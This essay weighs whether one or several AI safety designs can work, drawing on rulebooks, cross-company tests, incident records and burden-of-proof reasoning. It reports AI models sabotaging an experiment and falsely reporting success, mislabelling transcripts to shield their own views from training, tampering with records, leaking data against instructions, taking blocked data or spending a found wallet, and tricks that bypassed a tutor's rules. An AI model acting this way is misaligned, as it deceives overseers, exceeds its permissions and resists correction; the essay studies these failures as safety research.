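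In one version, the judge's prompt stated that the developer would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 attempts. When the prompt stated that the developer would instead discourage the behaviour in "compliant" transcripts, the error rate fell to 3%. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the stated use of the labels must have influenced the model's answers. In the first version, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 17% of the time even when it could decline to label.

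Karnofsky could fairly reply that this isn't a tool in his sense, since his tool has no preference about how people use its output. But by that definition, restricting a model to answering questions isn't enough to make it a tool. Its builders must also ensure that its answers don't depend on the effects it expects them to have, which is close to Yudkowsky's point in 2012.

A more recent proposal tries to do this from the start. Scientist AI, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, combines a system that forms theories about the world with one that answers questions and gives the probability that each answer is right. Its designers want to train it to estimate probabilities correctly rather than to achieve goals. It would differ from both an agent with ideal values and an agent that accepts correction.

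In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider Scientist AI promising but give several reasons for doubt. It will probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers will be tempted to use those instead. Goal-seeking might also emerge in any sufficiently capable system. And an AI that only answers questions could still persuade people to give it more power, or help someone who wants to do harm. Scientist AI will count as a second working design only when someone shows that it behaves as planned in a highly capable system.

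### Two rulebooks

Some rival designs are already in wide use. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both specify values, but are organised differently. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic also ranks the people who instruct Claude, but relies more on describing good values and asking Claude to use its judgement.

In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, the Model Spec and the constitution both lead an AI agent to refuse. The agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. He has paid himself a $35,000 "consulting fee" and wants to hide it from investors. Under the Model Spec, the agent should refuse to help with anything illegal but should not act "as an enforcer of laws or morality". Under the constitution, it should raise concerns or decline to continue.

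OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke the Model Spec in opposite ways. In one run, it sent 11 investors a misleading notice and removed the payment from a company file, though it refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another, it warned the investors from Marcus's laptop after he told it to stop.

The documents differ more about whistleblowing. In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked inside a fictional Anthropic that had published a misleading safety result. After managers dismissed its concerns and the system blocked its email to outside auditors, Claude gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. The Model Spec's rule against acting as an enforcer explicitly mentions whistleblowing. Lynch and colleagues call the constitution ambiguous here, because under it Claude should object to concealing risks from the public but also choose the most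 cautious course.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, prefers detailed rules. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), he argues that an AI should follow its specification and turn to higher values only where the specification is unclear. He accepts that this rules out an AI that behaves like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack.

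Developers also disagree about how to handle risky requests. The older method is to train a model either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025, a method based on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request looks harmful. The model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous details.

This method addresses a problem Barak describes, in which perhaps 90% of the people who ask a certain biology question have good reasons, 10% do not, and the model can't tell them apart. Refusing fails the 90%, while a full answer also helps the 10%. A partial answer is a compromise, although someone patient might piece together the missing details from many such answers. OpenAI (2025) partly credits the method for GPT-5's improved resistance to misuse.

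Whether these count as different designs depends on how we classify them. Their value specifications and refusal policies differ, but both companies train large neural networks on human writing and then adjust them using feedback. Their products can therefore serve as counterexamples to the claim that only one rulebook works at today's level of ability, but not to the claim that only networks trained on human writing are safe, since they are all networks of that kind.

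### Testing the models side by side

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, including o3, which reasons in writing before it answers.

The models differed most in how often they answered factual questions without searching the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more false statements. On a second set of questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. The companies had mostly made different choices about when a model should decline to answer.

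In another test, each model acted as a mathematics tutor that must not give away full solutions, and users tried to persuade it to do so. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity, such as a message from a "program director" or a student with an urgent exam, but it often accepted a claim that the rules had changed. o3 showed the opposite pattern. But some requests worked on at least five of the seven model versions tested. The most effective request came from a user who calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, and it worked on six.

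The two companies' models were closest in the tests of scheming. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests, designed 13 scenarios that tempt a model to break a promise, fake its results or sabotage a piece of work, and ran each one 100 times per model. The companies' results were almost the same, even though OpenAI had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller models. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed more.

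VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found that reasoning models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more open to misuse. In one of OpenAI's tests, however, the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off.

A year later, Lynch and colleagues put 14 models from six companies through simulated jobs. One was the fraud case. In another, the project lead had overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a file of zeros so that the training seemed to run normally but changed nothing. It then reported success, and disclosed what it had done only when the project lead asked directly. The table shows how many runs out of 20 involved each behaviour, for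 one model from each company.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Openly interfered with it | Tampered with Marcus's records | Leaked safety data outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The models failed in different ways. Grok 4.3 rarely overrode the researchers running the experiment but nearly always helped the fraudster tamper with the records. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less willing to tamper with the records but usually overrode the researchers. Opus 4.8 did fairly well on both.

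That doesn't make Opus 4.8 the safest design. With only 20 runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues, several of whom work or have worked with Anthropic, searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail, so a low number for another model may only mean that they never found a scenario that makes it fail. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, so it might behave differently in real work.

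The labelling experiment reversed the ranking. When honest labels would have helped train away the refusals, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of attempts. The rates for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were between 1% and 14%. The choice of material mattered here too, because the transcripts covered issues on which Claude models tend to have strong views.

### What the incident records add

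Incidents outside such simulations are harder to compare, because the records depend on what companies notice and choose to publish. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed many of them only months later.

In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. It questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical and then continued. OpenAI's automated grader marked some of its answers correct and did not consistently flag the intrusion. In another case, on 26 June, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to complete a test. OpenAI discovered this in September. In the most recent case, on 6 October, one of the graders tried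 to upload fraudulent reports about its own findings. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and testing and extended its monitoring.

Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases during security tests. In each case, an outside partner had built the test and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a batch that the search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised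 actions online in a British evaluation.

The widest collection is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke such behaviour. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five the deception might have survived a closer look by the user. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic's count is higher because it published more detail, and does not show that its models behaved worse.

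No agent in METR's list disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. METR thinks agents are far from able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

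Several designs are workable for the tasks that companies now give to AI. They fail in different ways, and people can still detect and correct the failures. It is unclear whether any of these designs would be safe in a far more capable system, because much of their present safety depends on agents being unable to hide what they do.

### Many layers instead of one insight

Barak doubts that any single design will make AI safe. He expects no "magic" insight, and thinks AI safety will resemble computer security, where people combine many imperfect protections. Good ideas also take time to spread. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Similarly, even a brilliant discovery about AI safety would be of little use to companies that had not already built the means to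 apply it.

He also thinks detecting dangerous behaviour matters more than preventing it. Someone trying to get a dangerous answer past a model's refusals needs to succeed only once, but has to escape detection every time. If a monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each attempt, a person who makes 20 attempts has only about a 1% chance of escaping notice. This calculation assumes that the monitor's chances of noticing each attempt are independent, which is false if the person has found a wording that the monitor never recognises.

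Barak writes that safety "will require" several layers. This is a necessary condition, but many combinations of methods could meet it, so his view is far from the claim that only one design is right. His case also depends on his stated assumption that future AI will largely be a scaled-up version of today's. If it isn't, experience with today's layers will be a poorer guide. He notes that even aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold, and he doesn't think AI developers have that long.

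### When the layers fail together

Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all ten would fail at once one time in ten billion. Correlated failures could make that risk as high as 10%.

Real safeguards probably fail partly independently and partly together. Suppose that each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing independently, and that there is also a 1% chance of some condition that defeats them all. One safeguard then leaves a risk of about 11%, two leave about 2%, three leave 1.1%, and ten leave 1.0%. With ten, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared condition, and more safeguards of the same kind will not reduce it.

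A classic software experiment shows how easily people underestimate such shared conditions. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs written independently, at two universities, to the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as unrelated errors would have produced. Programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

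Having several versions may still help, since most errors in the experiment affected only one program. But the experiment shows that separate teams are not enough to make errors independent. AI companies have even more in common than those programmers did, including similar training data and methods, and staff who move between them.

Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by seven methods of aligning AI. Three were Scientist AI, feedback from people, and feedback from other AIs. The other four were training a strong model under a weaker supervisor, having two AIs debate in front of a judge, adjusting a network's internal signals for concepts such as honesty, and amplification, Christiano's plan for building a capable system from weaker ones. In the table, a cross means the condition may make the method fail, and a question mark means Dung and Mai were unsure.

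| Method | High cost | Sudden or extreme advances | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking is as hard as doing | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weaker supervisor | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Internal signals | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
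| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

All five conditions that may defeat human feedback may also defeat AI feedback and training under a weaker supervisor, so a company that used all three methods could see them fail together. Debate and adjusting internal signals complement each other much better, because only bad generalisation may defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend finding out whether developers can combine the two.

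These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. For example, their table says that amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but their text says that it may be prone to both. The overlap among the three cheap methods is the firmest result, because all three adjust the same kind of pretrained network by rewarding or correcting its answers, which explains why they overlap.

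The labelling experiment suggests another shared weakness. Lynch and colleagues describe how a research agent might sabotage a training run it objects to, and a second AI reviewing the transcript might not report it because it shares the objection. The company would then get no warning, despite having two layers in place. A judge from another company might help, since other companies' models rarely mislabelled these transcripts, but the tutoring test shows that the same trick can also work on models from rival companies.

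Training could also make rival models more alike. More varied training with the same amount of computing power may favour strategies that work across many kinds of task.

Suppose a company replaces one kind of training task with ten but does the same total amount of training. A habit that is rewarded in only one kind of task now gets a tenth of the practice, while a strategy that works in all ten gets as much as before. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Varied training may therefore encourage reward-seeking, although developers might have hoped it would teach a model to behave well everywhere.

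Reward-seeking is dangerous when graders miss cheating, as OpenAI's did in the hospital data case. Forlini quotes Bengio's warning that when a scoring program misses the cheating, it "pays out anyway", making cheating more likely next time. If several companies train on many kinds of task with imperfect graders, their models could learn to seek reward whether the company's rulebook is a constitution or a Model Spec. To prevent that, the companies would have to change what their training rewards.

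## Deciding who has to prove what

Nobody has shown that only one design can make highly capable AI safe, or that two different designs can. Companies, funders and legislators have to make decisions anyway. Each side in the dispute tends to treat its own position as the default until somebody refutes it, so those decisions depend a lot on who has to prove what.

### Who has to speak, and how much they have to show

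The philosopher Douglas Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, gives the usual starting rule as "He who asserts must prove", but people can take on a burden of proof by accident. In one of his examples, a member of parliament asks why her constituents are the targets of such savage and unacceptable cutbacks. The minister answers that the government is retraining workers as humanely as it can. He has accepted her description of the cuts, which he could have asked her to justify. When someone asks a researcher why she is wasting money on a design that can't work, she makes the same mistake if she answers that it doesn't cost much.

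Walton repeats a warning from Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric, that taking on the burden of proof unnecessarily is like marching troops out of a fort they could easily hold and losing in the open field. A researcher who only wants to keep studying a design can ask her critics to show that it can't work. But a company that wants to release a product has to show that it is safe, and finding holes in the arguments against it doesn't do that.

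A duty to have evidence is also different from a duty to present it. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, compare this to a visa, which a visitor to the United States needs all the time but has to show only at places like the airport. They argue that when people only want to know what is true, the duty to have evidence falls equally on both sides. Anything that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount, so neither can need a stricter standard. They agree on this with Dare and Kingsbury (2008), who think one-sided burdens are much rarer than most people suppose.

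Even then, the duty to present evidence often falls on one side, because people have limited time and want to search efficiently. If a stranger says his name is Chris, anyone who doubts it should explain why. If someone says the Crimean War was faked, that person should present evidence first. If one side already holds the evidence, it is quicker for that side to produce it, which is why tax offices ask taxpayers for their records.

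The last two cases both apply to AI. The claim that only one design can ever work is surprising because it covers designs nobody has invented yet, so whoever makes it should present evidence first. A developer has the training records and test results for its own model, so it can present evidence about that model's safety far more easily than an outsider can.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have questioned whether the legal idea of a burden of proof belongs in ordinary arguments, because a court must reach a verdict while people in a discussion can just become more or less confident. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) answers this objection with an example from the legal scholar Wigmore. A property owner wants a friend to invest in his property, and another man advises the friend against it. If the friend remains in doubt, he keeps his money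 and the owner doesn't get the investment. Wigmore called the owner's burden "the risk of nonpersuasion".

To find out who carries the burden of persuasion in practice, we can ask what happens if neither side persuades anyone. In a criminal trial, the defendant goes free. In AI development, the company goes on building unless a law or its own rules require otherwise. The burden then falls on the people who think the company's design is dangerous, whether or not it should.

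### When a lack of evidence counts

People often defend a position by saying that nobody has disproved it. Logic textbooks call this the argument from ignorance and treat it as a fallacy, but Walton gives three cases in which drawing a conclusion from missing evidence is reasonable. If the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a spy, we can tentatively conclude that he isn't one. If a customer has lost her receipt and can't show that she left a dress at the cleaner's, a judge can rule against her. If Larry picks up a gun and doesn't know whether it is loaded, he should treat it as loaded.

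The reason is different in each case. If Bob were a spy, the investigators would probably have found something. The customer loses because she had the burden of proof, so it wouldn't help her to answer that the cleaner can't prove she *didn't* leave the dress. Larry has learned nothing about the gun, but treating a loaded gun as empty is a far worse mistake than the reverse.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give a formula for cases like Bob's. Their example is a drug that has shown no toxic effects in tests, and the same reasoning applies to an AI system that has shown no dangerous behaviour. Let d be the probability, before testing, that the system is dangerous. Let c be the proportion of dangerous systems that the tests catch, and s the proportion of safe systems that they clear. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the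 system is safe is

s(1 − d) / (s(1 − d) + (1 − c)d).

Suppose the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that the tests clear 95% of safe systems. If they catch 90% of dangerous ones, a clean result raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 90%. If they catch only 20%, it rises to just 54%. A developer who reports that nobody has found a problem has therefore told us very little until we know how good the tests were at finding one. An AI that recognises the tests and behaves well on purpose would make the share of dangerous systems they catch very small.

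Hahn and colleagues also consider what to infer from silence. Suppose a colleague is organising a picnic and tells you that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. You can conclude that Smith is coming if everybody has replied, but you learn nothing from the message if nobody has. In an experiment, 72 students judged such inferences differently depending on the source. They gave an average of 6.2 out of 10 to the conclusion that a library book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say it was missing, but only 4.0 to the conclusion that it was missing because the catalogue didn't say it was on the shelf.

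The lack of any reported second safe design is weak evidence that only one exists, because few people have looked for another. A failed search is some evidence, as the no-alternatives theorem shows, but only in proportion to how much of the range of possible designs it covered.

### One example would be enough

Aijaz and colleagues retell a story about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told Steuermann he had written an essay proving that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said he played it from memory. The man thought for a moment and replied, "You're lying."

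One working alternative would refute the claim that only one design can make AI safe. It would also prove the opposing claim, that other designs work too. No number of failed designs could strictly disprove that opposing claim, because the next one might work.

The claim that other approaches work too needs evidence. Steuermann could supply it by playing, but nobody has yet demonstrated a second safe design, or even a first, for AI far beyond human ability. This claim and the claim that only one approach works could both be false, because perhaps no approach works, so an argument against one is not an argument for the other.

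The philosopher Bill Lycan, whom Aijaz and colleagues discuss, holds that anyone who claims that something is impossible must argue for it, unless the impossibility is obvious. On a strong reading, this means we may believe without any evidence that the thing is possible. Aijaz and colleagues call this very controversial. On a weaker reading, people who think it possible don't have to add to their case until their opponents say something new. The weaker reading is enough to justify looking further for a second design, but it doesn't justify confidence that researchers will find one, let alone in time.

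How much the critics of a uniqueness claim must show depends on what they say. Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, distinguishes a *dispute*, in which both sides have something to prove, from a *dissent*, in which one side only casts doubt. An atheist who argues with a believer has to show that God doesn't exist, while an agnostic only has to show that the believer's arguments fail. Likewise, someone who says that several designs will work has as much to prove as someone who says only one will, while someone who says only that we don't know has less to prove. Until there is better evidence, the reasonable default is to believe neither claim.

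### Three places to put the burden

Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI but was not speaking for it, puts the burden of proof on whoever says that people can build powerful AI safely. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, he called it "very, very weird" that critics of such a powerful new technology have to make an airtight case that it is dangerous, when its builders don't have to make one that it is a good idea. He thought even sharing the burden equally would be an improvement.

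One of Sabien's reasons is that the experts disagree. Nuclear physicists don't differ wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, because they understand it. Sabien argues that if AI experts can't settle whether an invention will kill everyone, their disagreement shows that none of them understands it well enough. Surveys do show a split. In one cited in *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 36% of AI researchers agreed at least weakly that AI could cause a disaster as bad as a full-scale nuclear war within the next century. The question was about danger in general, so the survey doesn't show how many researchers think only one design could prevent the disaster. The split doesn't show that the pessimists are right either, but it does make it harder for developers to meet a high standard of proof by citing the experts who agree with them.

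Drug regulation offers a comparison. Contaminated imports of heparin, a blood thinner, killed patients in the United States. Walton describes the argument of a congressional committee member, who said that American regulators had to show at the border that an imported ingredient was unsafe and proposed that the importer should have to show that it was safe. Sabien wants to move the burden of proof for AI in the same direction.

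He can argue this without claiming that there is only one right way to make AI safe. He describes Yudkowsky, his colleague at MIRI, as "fairly agnostic" about how people will build advanced AI, and says that the architecture hardly matters to the outcome unless a particular one makes reliable alignment possible. He objects that nobody has shown any design to be safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro put the burden of proof on their rivals by demanding that they explain how other approaches guarantee success. So far, neither side can fully meet that demand. But even if no rival ever does, their failure wouldn't show that proof is the only way to make AI safe.

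The remaining option is to put the burden of proof on whoever claims there is only one right way to make AI safe. "He who asserts must prove" and Lycan's principle both support this, and the claim also rules out a great deal on limited evidence.

We can accept this and still agree with Sabien, because he is talking about a different claim. A developer may have to provide evidence that its system is safe, and a critic who says no other kind of system could be safe has to provide evidence for that claim. The table shows who has to support each claim and what should happen if they can't.

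| Claim | Who has to support it | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| "This system is safe enough to release." | The developer that wants to release it | The developer doesn't release it |
| "Only this design can be safe." | Whoever says so | Research on other designs continues |
| "That design can never work." | The critic who says so | Its supporters may go on studying it |
| "Several designs will work." | Whoever says so | Nobody relies on having a second one |

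One side's failure to prove its claim doesn't prove a different claim made by the other. If a developer hasn't proved that their system is safe, it doesn't follow that a rival's system is the only safe kind. It is also a mistake for the developer to conclude that their system is safe because the rival hasn't proved that only one kind is, and this mistake is more dangerous if the developer is about to switch the system on.

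A burden of proof is reasonable only if someone could meet it. Walton reports a similar complaint about the *precautionary principle*, which places the burden on people who propose an action that might do severe or irreversible harm. Critics say it could stop any new food, because no one can prove with certainty that a food is safe. They also blame a cholera outbreak on fear of chlorinated water. The principle doesn't specify how strong the proof has to be, and it can apply to both sides at once, since banning a technology is also an action.

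### How sure is sure enough?

Aijaz and colleagues describe a man who wants to clean his sibling's gutters, but his ladder is too short. His sibling's house has a longer one, but he doesn't know whether it is safe. He needs good evidence that it is safe before he climbs it, but he can leave it alone without evidence that it is unsafe, because falling would be far worse than leaving the gutters dirty. By contrast, a driver who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork in the road loses as much by wrongly turning left as by wrongly turning right, so she should take whichever road has more evidence in its favour.

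The strength of evidence we need depends on how much we would lose from each possible mistake. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) makes the same point about arguments for action. The warning that legalising cannabis will lead to more heroin use is much stronger than the warning that it will lead to more reggae, even if both are equally likely.

We can turn this into a rule. Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Let A be the loss from acting on the claim if it is false, and B the loss from not acting on it if it is true. Acting then costs (1 − p)A on average, and not acting costs pB. Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)A, which is the same as

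p > A/(A + B).

Suppose a government is considering a ban on research into every AI design but one, because an adviser says that only that one can be safe. If the adviser is wrong, the ban might stop the work that would have produced a safe AI, say a loss of 20. If the adviser is right and the government allows the research, it wastes money on hopeless projects, a loss of 2. The government should impose the ban only if the adviser has more than a 20/22, or 91%, chance of being right. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so a criminal court would need the same confidence to convict if it thought convicting an innocent person was ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

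Suppose a company is deciding whether to deploy a system as safe. If the system is dangerous, deploying it causes 1,000 units of harm. If it is safe and the company holds it back, people lose 10 units of benefit from the delay. The company should deploy it only if the probability that it is safe is above 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. In the earlier testing example, a clean result would raise the probability that high only if the tests caught about 99% of dangerous systems.

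Whether to deploy a design and whether to ban research into other kinds are independent decisions. Someone who thinks the design is 95% likely to be safe, and 60% likely to be the only kind that could be safe, should oppose both the deployment and the ban.

The losses are guesses, and people who disagree about them will disagree about the threshold. A supporter of the ban could object that the loss from allowing the research is much higher than 2, because somebody may deploy a rival design that only looks safe. If that raises the loss to 200, the threshold for the ban falls to 9%. But a strict rule about deployment could prevent most of this loss without stopping the research. The higher figure is right only if the research is dangerous in itself, or if nobody can enforce the rule.

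A developer could also object that if it waits, a more careless competitor will deploy something worse. If this raises the harm of waiting from 10 to 500, the developer needs to be only 67% confident that its system is safe before deploying it, rather than 99%. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, each will deploy a system with up to a one in three chance of being dangerous, to stop the others from doing the same.

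McBurney and Parsons (2001) argue that regulators of environmental risks should choose acceptable error rates case by case, because scientists' default rates may not suit decisions about risk. That is good advice for AI as well. The formula compares only two options, and there are often better ones. The man with the gutters could test the ladder, and a developer could release a system to a few users under close supervision, where the harm from a mistake would be far less than 1,000.

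### The case for false alarms

A *false alarm* here means rejecting a design that would have worked. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) argues that researchers should prefer false alarms, which he calls false negatives, to trusting a design that then fails. He expects advanced AI to end in either great success or catastrophe, with little in between. Wrongly rejecting a design delays safe AI, but wrongly trusting one leads to an astronomically large loss.

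Allowing more false alarms, where a review rejects safe designs, can make its approvals much more reliable. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 proposed designs would be safe. A lenient review accepts 90 of the safe designs and 180 of the unsafe ones, so a design that passes has a 33% chance of being safe. A strict review accepts only 40 of the safe designs but just 9 of the unsafe ones, so a design that passes has an 82% chance of being safe. That is still well below 99%, even though the strict review rejects most of the safe designs.

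Worley also suggests choosing assumptions by asking how much harm each would do if it were false. For example, he recommends that developers not build an AI on the assumption that people can know moral facts. Suppose an AI wrongly takes the Golden Rule to be such a fact, and Alice wants cake but would rather nobody else had any. The AI reasons that people should treat others as they want to be treated, infers that Alice can't really want cake, and gives her none.

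We can apply the same test to the assumption that only one design can work. Funders who wrongly assume this may abandon a design that would have succeeded, while those who wrongly assume that several might work waste some money. So Worley's preference for false alarms is a good reason to be strict about deploying a design, but not to stop studying the others.

Worley's argument is weaker if false alarms do more harm than a delay would. He assumes that people will eventually build advanced AI. If researchers reject a design that would have worked, somebody may build an AI with a worse one, and the false alarm would then lead to catastrophe. His comparison of the two losses holds only if people wait until a design passes.

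Cappelen and colleagues make a more radical challenge, which is that safety measures can increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

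- An AI safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't add the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion, and they ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which step is wrong. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because that doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

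An optimist could reject the first step by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. One reply is that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that each improvement is harder than the last, while doing damage needs no precision. Another is that even if AI's power to protect people keeps pace with its power to harm them, harm will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later that happens, the worse it will be.

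Others could reject the second step by arguing that people can prepare for failures and limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary precautions, such as developing an antiviral drug against a known virus, but doubt that such measures can cope with the worst disasters. Critics could also argue that people will learn from the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their own argument applies again to every later climb, though they admit they can't decisively refute someone who thinks one serious failure would end all climbing.

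Much of this assumes that AI keeps getting more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues leave open the possibility that people will choose not to build extremely powerful AI, just as a climber who can't reach the top safely might still stop on a ledge. It also matters whether failure is certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, failure is certain and does 10 units of harm, while with the measure, a failure would do 30. The measure makes things worse if failure remains certain, but better if it cuts the chance of failure below one in three.

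Even so, the argument adds to the developer's burden of proof. A company that cites a safety measure as its reason for deploying a more powerful system has to show that the measure reduces the chance of failure enough to offset the greater harm the system could do. In the deployment example, if the harm from a failure rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the probability that the system is safe has to rise from 99.0% to 99.7%.

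### Dividing a research budget

Funders who are unsure about a uniqueness claim can give the favoured design most of the money and spend the rest on other designs. How much those should get depends on how likely they are to work and how quickly extra money stops helping.

Suppose a funder has 10 units of research to divide between designs A and B. The probability q that a design can work at all is 30% for A and 10% for B. If a design can work, x units of research will get it to work with probability 1 − exp(−0.3x), so its overall chance of success is q(1 − exp(−0.3x)). The first unit spent on a workable design gives a 26% chance of success, but the tenth adds less than 2 percentage points.

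Spending everything on A gives a 28.5% chance of success. If the funder spends 7 units on A and 3 on B, A has a 26.3% chance of success and B has 5.9%, so if the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30.7%. Even an equal split, at 29.3%, is slightly better than giving everything to A, although A is three times as likely to be workable.

B should get nothing only if its q is below about 2%. The last small amount of money given to A does little, because A's chance of success has nearly levelled off by then, whereas the same amount would be B's first money. So someone who wants the funder to spend nothing on B has to show that B is about 98% certain to be unworkable, not just that A is much better.

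This result depends on the budget being large compared with the problem. If research is a third as productive (0.1 instead of 0.3), spending everything on A gives a 19.0% chance of success, while the 7 to 3 split gives 17.3%. The funder should then give B nothing unless its q is above about 14%. A small field with a hard problem may be right to concentrate on its best idea, even if nobody has shown that the other ideas can't work. As its budget grows, it has more reason to fund other ideas too.

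It also matters how the designs are related. The table keeps the original numbers and changes only this.

| Relation between the designs | All 10 units on A | 7 units on A, 3 on B |
|---|---|---|
| At most one of them can work | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| They are independent | 28.5% | 30.7% |
| B can work only if A can | 28.5% | 27.1% |

The top row weakens the case for using a uniqueness claim to argue against funding rivals. If at most one design can work and we aren't sure which, splitting the money is worth more than if the designs are independent, because B can then succeed only where A can't. To justify spending everything on A, the funder has to be nearly certain that A is the design that works, not just that only one design does.

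In the bottom row, the split does worse because B is never workable when A isn't, so the money spent on B would do at least as much good if it went to A. Most real pairs of designs are probably somewhere in between. With these numbers, the 7 to 3 split is better if A is workable in fewer than about 72% of the cases in which B is.

Correlated failure therefore matters in choosing what to study as well as in choosing safeguards. Suppose the funder could replace B with a third design that has a 15% chance of being workable but is workable only if A is. Considered alone, that design looks better than B, but the funder should still choose B because the third design would be no help if A turned out to be unworkable.

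## How safety rules treat alternative designs

A law that prescribes the wrong design binds every developer, whereas a funder who backs the wrong design wastes money but leaves other funders free to back the right one. The harm from such a law depends largely on how legislators write it.

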